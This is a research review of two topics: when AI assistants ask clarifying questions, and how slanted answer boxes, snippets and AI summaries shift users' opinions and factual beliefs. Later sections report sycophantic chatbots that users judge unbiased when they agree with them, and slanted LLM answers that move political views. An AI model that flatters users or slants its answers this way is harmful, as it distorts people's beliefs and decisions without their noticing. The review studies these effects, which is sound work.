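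A rare case can still matter if the harm is large. Suppose one in fifty people who ask a question takes blood thinners, and the standard answer would do that person 200 points of harm. Leaving out the warning would then do an average of 4 points of harm per person asking. Reading a sentence about blood thinners is a much smaller inconvenience, so the assistant should include it without asking.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this kind of reasoning to computer assistants. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a person's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the person, or opened the calendar without asking, depending on that probability and the expected benefits and drawbacks.

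Horvitz compared the expected value of opening the calendar with that of doing nothing. Each is an average of the values when the person wants the calendar and when they don't, weighted by the probability of each case. If opening a wanted calendar gains 6 points over doing nothing, and opening an unwanted one loses 4, opening it is better when the probability that the person wants it is above 4/(4 + 6), or 40%. LookOut asked when what the person wanted was less certain.

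Horvitz also recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it showed the likely week. A librarian who sends some general information along with a clarifying question does much the same.

### How often models ask

An assistant can use this rule only if it detects that a question has more than one reading. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten language models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, with an average of more than four readings each. For example, the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on whether the person means the 1982, 1999 or 2014 version.

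When the researchers asked models whether a question was ambiguous, most correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when given the same questions to answer, the models typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time. The models that asked clarifying questions most often, from Anthropic's Claude family, did so in only about 5% of ambiguous cases.

Su and Cardie conclude that models know a question is ambiguous without showing it. They suspect this happens because training has rewarded models for answers that human raters find helpful. The evidence for "knowing" is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because most of the models also labeled many clear questions ambiguous. If they had asked for clarification whenever they labeled a question ambiguous, they would have asked many needless questions. The researchers also told the models to answer directly, which may have made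 them less likely to ask.

Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate, but they asked clarifying questions even less often. AI summaries and other tools that search before they answer may have the same problem. A model can learn from a passage about the 1982 film who played Annie in it, but not which Annie the person has in mind.

All ten models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, are old, and companies have since released much stronger ones. Some newer products do ask users questions, and *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. In one case from *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding assistants, GPT-5 Coder asks whether "organize" means sorting a list, while weaker models ask inefficient questions or make unsafe assumptions. However, one case doesn't show how often newer models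 ask.

### Well-cited answers to a different question

The newest model with measured rates is GPT-5.4. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested it as a deep research agent, which runs many searches and then writes a long report with citations, so a misunderstanding at the start wastes a lot of work.

Wen and colleagues first looked at what people leave out. Three junior researchers used an agent called DR Tulu for their own work for two weeks, rewriting any question that got an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 cases, the final version contained something that the first had lacked:

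| What the first version left out | Share of the 176 cases |
|---|---|
| Scope, such as the period, place or population | 45% |
| The precise technical term | 37% |
| Preferences, such as how to compare the options | 33% |

Some questions lacked more than one of these. There were only three researchers, all in technical fields, so the exact shares may not hold for other people. Still, the list matches what Taylor's librarians tried to find out, and Belkin's account of people who can't specify what they don't know would lead us to expect missing terms.

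The researchers then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing tests, gave the edited questions to three agents, and scored each answer by how well it met the original need. Removing scope or technical terms usually lowered the scores significantly, while removing preferences often did not. Removing all three kinds of detail lowered average scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the test.

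One of the questions was about using an inhaled drug, tranexamic acid, to control bleeding after tonsil surgery. DR Tulu's answer scored 0.83 out of 1. When the question didn't mention tonsil surgery, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell to 0.42. But a missing detail doesn't always lower the score. When the researchers replaced "sodium hydroxide" and "zeolite" in another question with vaguer words, DR Tulu still wrote about those substances and scored higher than before.

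Readers could not have detected the problem by checking citations. About 71% of GPT-5.4's citations supported their claims when the questions were complete and 69% when they were vaguest, which was not a significant difference. The agents also searched more widely when details were missing, but more searching can't reveal which patients a doctor is asking about. They relied more on what they had learned in training and less on the user's words.

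GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 13% to 18% of the vaguest questions, while the other two agents did so on at most 2%. When only the scope was missing, GPT-5.4 asked less than 2% of the time, even though scope was the detail people omitted most often.

Sometimes the agents noticed a gap, stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, those answers lost more quality than answers from agents that had noticed no gap. The assumptions may not have caused the loss, because agents probably noticed the gaps that were hardest to fill. The scoring also didn't count how stating an assumption helps the reader, who can correct "I have assumed you mean adults" in a few words but may not realise that anything is wrong if the assumption is left unstated.

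### Reference librarians in the assistant's place

Would people welcome more questions? In *The Effects of System Initiative during Conversational Collaborative Search*, Avula, Choi and Arguello (2022) had reference librarians act as a search assistant. In a chat channel, 27 pairs of students planned a volunteering trip, a holiday and a dinner. They couldn't search the web themselves, so they sent requests to the librarian, who replied with one search result at a time.

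Each pair did three tasks under different rules. In one, the librarian could only send results. In another, the librarian could also ask clarifying questions. In the third, the librarian could send results, ask questions, and make suggestions, including unprompted ones.

When the librarian asked questions rather than only sending results, students rated their effort about 0.6 points lower on a seven-point scale and exchanged about 15 fewer messages. The questions made no significant difference to how useful, understanding or satisfying students found the assistant.

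When the librarian made unprompted suggestions, students found the librarian more disruptive than under either of the other rules, and were more frustrated than when the librarian only sent results. One said it felt like "spying". But the suggestions also helped them consider more aspects of the decision.

The study has limits as a guide to AI. The students knew that a human was replying, which may have made them more patient. They also got only one result per request, which made a poor guess matter more than it would on an ordinary results page. And nobody scored their final plans, so the study can't show whether the questions led to better decisions.

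In *Why and When*, Avula, Choi and Arguello (2023) analysed interviews in which the librarians explained their questions after each session. The librarians had asked about vague words such as "cheap" and "moderate", constraints the students hadn't mentioned, and requests too broad to search. They had also asked whether a condition was necessary. For example, when a pair wanted to know whether Uruguay or Chile had better nightlife in December, the librarian suspected that the month was making the search less effective and asked whether it mattered.

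Some of the librarians' best questions came after a search. One student asked how safe Karongwe was. The librarian thought it was a city, then learned from a search that it was a game reserve, where crime rates wouldn't really apply, and asked what the student meant by "safe". Searching helped the librarian notice an ambiguity, whereas the models in Su and Cardie's tests produced clarifying questions less often when given passages to read.

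### People check less after answering questions

Students in the librarian studies could complain about too many questions. A less obvious drawback is that people may check an answer less carefully after an assistant has consulted them about it. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 180 people recruited online, who each worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or buying a smart lock.

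Every decision came with three firm requirements. Half the participants received an answer immediately, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences and then received an answer that matched them. In both groups, one of the three answers was correct and each of the other two broke one requirement. For example, the lock had to be in place within a week, but the assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install it themselves and then recommend a self-install lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

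The researchers told participants to judge each answer against the requirements, but didn't tell them that some answers contained errors. These were the main results:

| Measure | No questions | Two questions | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
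| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Left the flawed paragraph unchanged | 57% | 66% | No |
| Named the error when asking for changes | 38% | 30% | No |
| Later reported having noticed the error | 50% | 40% | No |
| Opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |

People who answered questions also felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, but their trust in the assistant did not differ significantly. All the non-significant differences in the table point towards less scrutiny, so a larger study might confirm some of them.

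Overreliance, which means accepting a flawed answer that one could have rejected, probably explains only part of the rise from 39% to 52%. When the assistant didn't ask questions, it picked people's preferences at random, which gave them more reasons to ask for changes. Requests based on preference fell from 19% of answers to 11% when the assistant had asked. Some people in the group without questions therefore rejected flawed answers because they disliked an option, not because they had spotted the error.

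The participants who answered questions were also no worse at telling good answers from bad. They accepted correct answers 24 percentage points more often than flawed ones, compared with 22 points for the other group. They seem to have become more willing to accept any answer.

The best evidence that people checked the answer less carefully comes from within the group that answered questions. They named the error 23% of the time when it was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, compared with 37% when it was in a part it had not asked about. People who had said they would install the lock themselves, and then saw the assistant follow that choice, may have felt that installation was settled. Or the paragraph may have suited them better. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

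### Training models to ask

Developers can make models ask more often by telling them to, but the results are poor. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) tested this on questions about financial tables, such as one asking for a company's "operating loss carryforward" when the table gave figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model told to always ask first scored 0.18 out of 1 for matching the correct answer, compared with 0.31 when it never asked. A model that could choose whether to ask did so for about 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones, which is worse than choosing at random.

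Li and colleagues instead trained models with two kinds of reward. The first measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. A reply of "2019" raises that probability a lot, while a reply to "Could you tell me more?" may barely change it. The second reward concerns when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. It gets 0 for not asking about a clear question.

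The larger of their two models then scored 0.80. It asked for clarification on about 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. Because only 16% of the questions in this collection were ambiguous, about three in five of the model's clarifying questions would be unnecessary. On another test, *CLEAT* (2026) reports a similar rate of asking, 86% for vague instructions, and correct decisions about whether to ask in 84% of all cases.

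Other researchers limit the number of questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) builds on Horvitz and defines a question's value as the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the reply, minus the best it can expect without asking. In the first row of the melatonin table, the assistant can expect 9.5 points after a reply, before subtracting the effort of replying, and 8 without asking. The question is therefore worth 1.5 points, which is more than the 1 point of effort it takes to reply, so the assistant should ask it.

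Researchers trained a small model to write descriptions for an image generator. They removed up to 15 details from a full description of a photograph and gave the model the rest. A second model played a user who knew the full description but revealed only what the first model asked about. The reward was the share of missing details that the first model recovered. With one question allowed per missing detail, training raised that share from 28% to 78%. Training barely helped when the model couldn't ask anything, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

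The trained model also did better with people. Seventy-six participants tried to recreate a photograph by describing it, and could stop answering questions whenever they liked. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture, compared with 4.9 with the untrained version, and got closer matches in less time. However, they read and wrote more words in total because each exchange was longer.

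The trained model was worse at deciding when to stop asking questions. In simulations where it could choose, it asked too few and recovered less. Training it with simulated users who ran out of patience didn't help, even when it was tested with impatient users.

In programming, too many questions can be a problem for the model as well as the person. *Asking What Matters* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, reports that extra questions often failed to improve results or made them worse, partly because the replies filled the model's input with irrelevant details. The paper's trained model performed as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) describes training models under seven limits and reports a similar point beyond which the drawbacks of another question outweigh its benefits. The models learned to save their questions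 for harder problems.

After asking a clarifying question, a model still has to use the reply well. According to *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), training quickly improved two small models' decisions about whether to ask, but answering well afterwards remained the bottleneck. Librarians can fail at this too. In Avula's study, a student replied to a question by telling the librarian about food allergies, and the librarian sent a link about other allergies.

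A larger limitation is that the simulated users in these experiments know exactly what they want. Someone recreating a photograph can look at it again, but a parent worried about melatonin has nothing equivalent to check. Models trained with these users may get good at asking for details that people forgot to mention without learning to help people who don't yet know what they need.

### Better fit or closer checking?

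Zheng and colleagues gave both groups the same share of flawed answers, so their experiment measured how clarifying questions affect checking but not how many errors the questions prevent. People accepted flawed answers 52% of the time after answering questions, compared with 39% otherwise. By a rough calculation, people will accept fewer flawed answers overall if asking questions reduces the number of flawed answers by more than a quarter.

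In the melatonin example, asking reduces the share of answers to the wrong question from 30% to 5%. At Zheng's rates, about 12% of people would accept a wrong answer after a guess, and fewer than 3% after a clarifying question. These rates come from shopping and travel decisions and could be quite different for medicines, but asking would still be better unless the difference were very large.

Asking works well for filling in missing details, but this calculation covers only errors that the question can prevent. Asking the child's age won't stop an assistant from copying the wrong dose from a web page, and being asked may make the parent less likely to check the dose. People rarely catch such errors anyway. In a pilot with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues found that six spotted a broken requirement, but only one spotted a factual error that contradicted the sources.

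Zheng and colleagues suspect that people check less because the exchange makes them feel understood. If so, unnecessary questions like those Li's model asked would reduce checking without improving anything.

Zheng and colleagues suggest three ways to limit the loss of scrutiny, but haven't tested them. One is for the assistant to check its own answer more thoroughly on the points it asked about, since people look at those least carefully. This is probably the best of the three, because the user doesn't have to do anything. It would suit requirements the user has stated, such as the one-week deadline for the lock, but it can't cover those they never mentioned.

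The assistant could also show which requirements it has checked and which parts of the answer rest on assumptions. But a label such as "installation: covered" could make people even less likely to check for themselves. A useful note to the parent might be "This is for a healthy six-year-old. I don't know whether he takes any other medicines."

The last suggestion is to follow the answer with a question that prompts the person to check it against their requirements. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which prompts to stop and think reduced overreliance, though people liked them less. In their own study, people who later said they had noticed the error left the flawed paragraph unchanged 24% of the time, but those who had only suspected a problem did so 90% of the time, almost as often as people who had noticed nothing. A question like "Will the lock arrive before your deadline?"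 might get people who suspect a problem to act on it.

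## How an answer box changes opinions on disputed questions

An answer box that takes a side may change someone's opinion on a disputed question, such as whether pupils should wear school uniforms. The person asking has nothing like the deadline against which someone buying a smart lock can check an assistant's answer. Researchers have measured the effect on opinions by randomly giving people answers that lean opposite ways and comparing their views afterwards.

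### Slanted rankings

The research began with ordinary lists of links. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India. Participants searched for information about political candidates and got results that favoured one of them. According to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, the slanted results could shift the voting preferences of 20% to 80% of undecided voters. Epstein and Robertson called this the search engine manipulation effect.

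A slanted ranking puts one side's pages first, and people usually end up reading more pages from that side too. Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, tried to separate the effect of order from the effect of reading more pages from one side. They gave 364 people with mild views ten search results on a question such as whether zoos should exist. Five results were always in favour and five against, and only the order varied. Afterwards 70% of people had moved at least one point on a seven-point scale. They moved about as far when the two sides were mixed as when one side filled the top half of the page. A further analysis suggested that people tended to adopt the majority view among the results they examined.

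The experiment had two weaknesses. People had to spend at least two minutes on the page, and they clicked further down it than searchers usually do, which would weaken any effect of order. The main test also measured only how far people's opinions moved, not the direction. If a slanted order moved opinions towards one side, and a mixed order moved them equally far in different directions, the test would show no difference.

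### Answer boxes and spoken replies

In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested single answers on 1,736 Americans, using candidates for prime minister of Australia whom hardly any participants knew. Each person read short neutral biographies, said how they would vote, used a simulated search engine or voice assistant, and then voted again.

In the first experiment, the search results already favoured one candidate. Adding an answer box with the same slant made no significant difference to votes, though people clicked on 21% fewer results. In the second, with 177 people, the results alternated between the candidates, and only the box favoured one overall, with wording such as "Julia Gillard is the better candidate". Votes shifted towards the candidate favoured in the box by 38.6%.

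If 100 undecided voters would have split 50 to 50, a shift of 38.6% moves about 19 of them, for a result of 69 to 31. On a scale from −5 to +5, the average preference moved by less than one point. People did not come to like or trust the favoured candidate significantly more than the other one. The groups were small enough for chance to matter. Among the 58 people who saw no box, Gillard's share of the vote rose from 41% to 52%. But some people saw a box favouring Gillard and others saw one favouring her opponent, so a general drift towards her should mostly cancel out of the 38.6%.

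In the third experiment, 1,138 people asked questions of an imitation of Amazon's Alexa. One spoken reply shifted votes by 43.8%, and six replies with the same slant shifted them by 65.8%. About 41% of those who heard six slanted replies complained of bias. When the second of the six replies favoured the other candidate, only 7% complained of bias, and votes still shifted by 50%.

One question was which candidate wanted a stronger relationship with the United States. Some people heard that Scott Morrison did and that Bill Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China. Others heard the same reply with the names reversed. An American who knows almost nothing else about either man has some reason to vote for the one described as wanting closer ties with the United States, so the experiment partly measures sensible use of the only relevant information people had. The result is still worrying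 because the two replies contradict each other, yet each moved people toward the candidate it favored.

Epstein and colleagues estimate that slanted answers could shift more than 2.9 million votes in a US national election, even if only 10% of voters were undecided. The estimate assumes that these answers would sway undecided Americans as much as they swayed the study's participants, who were given answers about two candidates they didn't know. By election day, most undecided voters have heard a great deal about both candidates, so the estimate is probably much too high.

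### One snippet above balanced results

*Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) covered three topics: school uniforms, whether obesity is a disease, and whether intellectual property rights should exist. The 182 participants had only mild views on their topic, or none. Each saw a featured snippet that took one side, above nine ordinary results that alternated between the two sides. All the results came from sources the researchers judged credible, and participants could open the pages.

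People who saw a snippet in favour became more favourable by an average of 0.55 points on a seven-point scale, and those who saw one against became less favourable by an average of 0.28 points. The gap between the groups was 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a few minutes of searching. But by the researchers' count, only about a quarter of participants followed the snippet's stance, so the averages include many people whose opinions didn't change or moved away from it.

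Some participants also adopted the snippet's reasoning. The researchers sorted arguments into seven kinds, such as moral, economic and functional. Of 99 people who had not already used the snippet's kind of argument, 32 (32%) used it afterwards, compared with the 14% the researchers expected by chance.

This second result is weaker than the first. The 14% figure is right only if all seven kinds of argument are equally likely, but someone discussing patents is surely more likely to mention money than divine truth. Every page on a topic also contained the same four strong passages at the top, and only the first appeared as a snippet. A better test would have compared how often people adopted the same argument from a snippet and from an ordinary result.

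The participants don't seem to have been careless. One doubted that the snippet came from a reputable source. Another had thought of intellectual property as a matter for artists, but after searching wrote about products that society can't do without. Neither education nor a longer search significantly affected whether people followed the snippet. Each person may have had a decent reason for changing their mind, but which way they tended to move depended on a passage the researchers had picked at random. Only 18% clicked on anything, and half of those clicks were on the snippet.

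Bink and colleagues also found one-sided snippets on Google for all three topics. Britannica's article on school uniforms gives arguments for and against, but Google's snippet from it showed only one side.

### AI summaries

Xu, Dash and colleagues (not the team that audited Google's AI Overviews) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025). They showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four of the twelve results on each page stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. About four in five people also saw a 100-word AI summary that gave only the benefits or only the harms.

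The summaries moved attitudes by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, or a quarter of a standard deviation. If we randomly picked one person who saw a summary of the benefits and one who saw no summary, the first would have the more favourable attitude about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect.

Effects on people's intentions and policy support were weaker and less consistent. Summaries of harms shifted both by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation, but summaries of benefits had no significant effect on either.

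The summaries added no new information, but they repeated one side's points from the results below, so repetition may explain part of the effect. The experiment didn't include a human-written box of the same length and slant, so it can't show whether people respond to AI in particular.

Some of the topics are also more settled than disputed. Health authorities have long warned against raw milk, for example, and the researchers had to tell some participants afterwards that they had read false claims. Participants saw only a static image of a search page with invented web addresses, and half of them finished the whole study in under five minutes.

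The headline figures from these experiments look very different, partly because the researchers measured different things. The table shows the difference in opinion between people who received opposite answers, as a share of the full opinion scale. The figures for the Australian candidates are approximate.

| Experiment | Gap between people who got opposite answers | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
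| Slanted answer box (Epstein and colleagues) | 1.8 of 10 points | 18% |
| One spoken reply (Epstein and colleagues) | 2.2 of 10 points | 22% |
| Featured snippet (Bink and colleagues) | 0.8 of 6 points | 14% |
| AI summary (Xu, Dash and colleagues) | 0.8 of 5 points | 15% |

The results are more alike than the figures "38.6%" and "a quarter of a standard deviation" make them look. One slanted answer seems to produce a modest gap in opinion, which is a little larger when people know nothing about the subject and get no other information.

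### Why a single answer moves people

One proposed explanation is anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first piece of information one gets. Another is primacy, the tendency to remember best what came first. If either is right, a box at the top of the page should have more effect than one lower down. Xu, Dash and colleagues tested this by putting some summaries in the middle of the results. Summaries of harms moved attitudes about a quarter of a point more when they were at the top than when they were in the middle. The difference was smaller and not significant for summaries of benefits, and position made no significant difference to intentions or policy support.

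Position probably matters a little, so moving the box down the page would remove only part of its influence. The experiment can't separate anchoring from primacy because nobody tested what people remembered.

Trust is another possible explanation. Epstein argues that people learn to trust the top result because most searches are for simple facts and the top result is usually right. In his view, they then carry that trust over to questions with no single right answer. Epstein and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which temporarily breaking that trust reduced the effect of slanted rankings.

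The evidence is inconsistent on whether people who trust AI more are more affected by its answers. In Xu, Dash and colleagues' experiment on AI summaries, people who trusted AI more were more affected on several measures. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), which used slanted AI answers about ranked-choice voting, people with more prior trust in AI were less affected. The timing of the trust questions may explain some of this difference. Xu, Dash and colleagues asked about trust after people had seen the page, so people the summary had just convinced may have reported more trust as a result.

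Noticing the slant doesn't reliably protect people either. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* reports that the few people who noticed slanted rankings shifted further than the rest. When a slanted box appeared above balanced results, people who noticed the slant shifted much less than those who didn't, by 12.5% compared with 44.4%. But only 23 people noticed it, and people who notice a slant may differ from others in many ways, such as how much they read.

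The best-supported explanation is that people are easier to sway when they know little about a subject or have no firm view. The experiments on candidates and snippets can't test this, because they left out nearly everyone who knew the subject or had a strong view. But earlier exposure to ranked-choice voting protected people from slanted answers about it. Familiarity also reduced the effect on attitudes of summaries of benefits, but not of summaries of harms. Firm views don't always protect people, at least in conversation. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people's opinions and budget choices moved towards a chatbot's slant regardless of their party.

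### Detail, confidence and agreement

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested how the way an AI answer is written changes its effect. Each of 304 people rated 24 statements from 0 to 100, read an AI reply to each, and rated it again. Half the statements were factual claims and half were opinions from an online debate forum. On the opinions, the AI was set up to agree with the person's first view half the time. After reading the replies, people agreed with the AI 65% of the time.

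Replies in a plain tone moved people an average of 15.6 points towards the AI's position. Emphatic replies, with words such as "undoubtedly", moved them 13.2 points, and hedged replies, with words such as "might" and "possibly", moved them 10.6 points. Emphatic replies made people change sides no more often than hedged ones did. Replies with several facts, sources and statistics moved people nearly four points further than brief ones. These figures combine facts and opinions, so the effects on opinions alone could differ.

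The model used the plain tone by default, and that tone was the most persuasive of the three. Stating uncertainty, as defenders of single answers often suggest, does seem to help, but in this study a hedged answer still shifted people's opinions about two-thirds as far as a plain one.

People also respond to flattery and agreement. In the study of ranked-choice voting, a flattering tone had its own effect, though a smaller one than the slant of the information. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes an experiment in which people considered chatbots that agreed with them unbiased and chatbots that disagreed highly biased. If that is typical, user ratings are a poor way to judge whether an assistant is fair.

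*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how agreement can mislead even a careful person. Someone who checks only cases where their theory predicts success will keep finding support for it, and will overrate that support if they don't account for how they chose those cases.

### How wording selects the answer

Search engines can also give people answers that support their views without any flattery, because people's own search terms help determine the answer. Stafford's *Confirmation bias in search* gives the example of searching for "health benefits of coriander". Pages containing the phrase "health benefits" match that search better, so pages in coriander's favour have an advantage.

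Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Snippets Show Contradictory Information, Study Finds* reports a clearer case, found by Sarah Presch of the software company Dragon Metrics. A search for "link between coffee and hypertension" produced a snippet from a Mayo Clinic article saying that caffeine can make blood pressure spike. A search for "no link between coffee and hypertension" produced a snippet from the same article saying that caffeine has no long-term effect.

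Both statements can be true, since something can raise blood pressure for an hour and make no difference over ten years. Each snippet could therefore be accurate but leave out half of what the article says. Google replied that people can scroll down to find diverse viewpoints, but most of Bink's participants did not click on anything.

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, measured how such wording affects beliefs. They randomly assigned 1,658 people to run opposite Google searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the difference between the groups' beliefs ranged from 0.3 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.4 for nuclear energy. When other people saw identical results under different search terms, their beliefs did not differ, so the gap came from the results rather than the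 wording alone.

The problem also appeared in a further study, in which 774 people read ChatGPT's replies to the same kinds of one-sided query. Their beliefs about nuclear energy, gas prices and crime differed by about half a standard deviation depending on the query, even though the replies acknowledged the opposing view.

These experiments gave everyone a one-sided query. When people wrote their own, only 9% to 34% of the queries were one-sided, depending on the topic, and they were fairly weakly linked to what people already believed. In a study of foods that participants chose themselves, only 8% said they had worded their search to confirm a belief. A parent who types "melatonin dangers" may just be worried, and still get a more alarming answer than one who types "melatonin for sleep".

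The choice of product also matters. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) ran 11,000 real queries through several search systems and found that the same query could produce different sources and framing depending on the system. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined 322 searches about pregnancy and baby care for which Google showed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet on the same page. The two were inconsistent in about a third of cases, mostly over numbers, and directly contradicted each other in only 1.8%.

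### Lasting effects, real searches and balanced summaries

The experiments on answer boxes and AI summaries measured opinions in the same session, usually within minutes. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly slanted content causes increasingly large shifts, so small effects might build up. This finding doesn't show that the effect of one box lasts through a week of other reading and conversation.

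Researchers also chose the topics and wrote or selected the slanted answers. Real searchers often know something about the subject and care about the result. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* tracked real searches and found that people were more likely to stop browsing after a page with an AI summary, but it did not record what they believed.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) estimates that 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. Those chatbots were not deliberately slanted, so their usual effect on opinions may be quite different from the effect of the one-sided answers in the experiments.

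The most important gap is that none of the experiments on answer boxes, snippets or AI summaries included a box that gave both sides fairly. They can show that opposite answers move people's opinions further apart, but not whether a balanced summary would leave those opinions unchanged or help people form better ones.

Leung and Urminsky came closest to testing this. When they made a search tool return broader results even for narrow queries, the wording of the query had less effect. Scientific American reports that people found the broader results just as useful and relevant, and that warning people about their search terms did little. Together with the ChatGPT result, this suggests that a balanced answer has to give the other side substantial space, and that adding "some experts disagree" to a one-sided answer probably isn't enough.

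## How an answer box changes whether people get the facts right

When a question has a known answer, an answer box that changes someone's mind may be correcting a mistake. Researchers can test this by asking people such a question, showing them a page of results, and asking again.

### Four medical questions

Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022), in *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users’ Credibility Judgements*, did this with 96 people in the United Kingdom. They asked whether melatonin helps with jet lag and whether sealants prevent tooth decay (both do). They also asked whether antioxidants help women who have trouble conceiving, and whether traction, a way of stretching the spine, relieves lower back pain (neither does). They took the right answers from Cochrane reviews, which combine evidence from clinical trials. In a pilot, most people had been unsure about all four.

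Each person answered all four questions, with a different kind of results page for each. One page had ten plain results. The other three had a featured snippet above nine plain results. The snippet was correct on one page, incorrect on another, and on the third it contradicted the answer the person had just given. Counting the snippet, every page had five correct results and five incorrect ones. People rated how credible each result was, but they couldn't open any of the results.

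| What people saw | Right before | Right after | Confidence before, out of 7 | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten plain results | 69.8% | 65.6% | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Correct snippet | 60.4% | 75.0% | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Incorrect snippet | 62.5% | 32.3% | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Snippet contradicting their first answer | 60.4% | 54.2% | 3.5 | 4.6 |

A correct snippet raised the share of right answers by about 15 percentage points, and an incorrect one cut it by 30. Both kinds made people more confident. People were just as confident after an incorrect snippet as after a correct one, although fewer than a third of those who saw an incorrect snippet had the right answer.

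People also rated the incorrect snippets as more credible than the correct ones (8.5 versus 6.8 on an 11-point scale). The wording of the particular snippets may explain this difference, because the researchers used only one correct and one incorrect snippet for each question.

The paper's test statistics are too large for 96 people. The test compares how many people switched from wrong to right with how many switched from right to wrong, and with 96 people the result can't be higher than 96. The paper gives 226 for the incorrect snippet. Each person rated ten results per page, so the researchers' data probably contained ten copies of every answer. The published figures fit that explanation, and dividing by ten gives the number of people who switched:

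| What people saw | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ten plain results | 10 | 14 |
| Correct snippet | 24 | 10 |
| Incorrect snippet | 4 | 33 |
| Snippet contradicting their first answer | 23 | 29 |

The effect of the incorrect snippet is still very strong with the smaller counts. A split as uneven as the one for the correct snippet would happen by chance only about one time in forty. The small declines after plain results and contradicting snippets could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that ten plain results leave people worse informed.

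Whether the snippet was true made surprisingly little difference. When a snippet contradicted their answer, people who were wrong switched to the right answer 62% of the time, and people who were right gave up their answer 53% of the time.

### How accurate must the box be?

An answer box improves on plain results only if it is right often enough to make up for the people it misleads. The first table gives two ways to estimate how often it must be right. Let p be the share of boxes that are correct.

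The first way uses changes from the starting level. A correct box adds 14.6 points, an incorrect one removes 30.2, and plain results remove 4.2. The box does as well as plain results when

14.6p − 30.2(1 − p) = −4.2

which gives a break-even of 58%. The second way uses the levels at which people finished:

75.0p + 32.3(1 − p) = 65.6

This gives 78%.

The estimates differ because people happened to start out better informed on the questions they got with plain results. They were right 69.8% of the time before seeing those results, compared with 60.4% before seeing correct snippets and 62.5% before seeing incorrect ones. This head start was luck, because the same people saw every kind of page and the researchers rotated the questions. Comparing final accuracy makes the box look worse because it includes the head start. Comparing changes in accuracy makes the plain results look worse than they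 were, because people had more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct.

A fairer estimate applies the switching rates to groups that all start at the same level. If 63% of people start out right, as they did overall, then 63% would be right after seeing plain results, 76% after a correct box and 33% after an incorrect one. Boxes would therefore have to be correct about 70% of the time to match plain results. With only 96 answers for each kind of page, the true break-even figure could easily be 15 points higher or lower.

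None of these figures applies directly to AI summaries. Half of the results were wrong by design. If a real search returns mostly correct pages, the plain list will do better than it did in the study, and the box will have to be more accurate to beat it. The researchers also picked questions that most people were unsure about, which probably gave the box more influence than it would have on a familiar subject. And a snippet gives one short answer, whereas an AI summary makes about 13 separate claims, so it can be right that melatonin helps with jet lag but wrong about the dose.

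### When people can open the pages

In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) used three of the same questions but let people type their own searches and open the results. Each of the 261 participants answered one question. One group had only plain links. A second also had an AI summary that the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer. A third had the wrong summary and a chatbot that coached them in checking sources but didn't answer the question itself.

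Among people shown plain links, 65.9% got the right answer, compared with 43.2% of those shown an incorrect summary, so being able to open pages gave people only limited protection. Confidence was about the same in every group.

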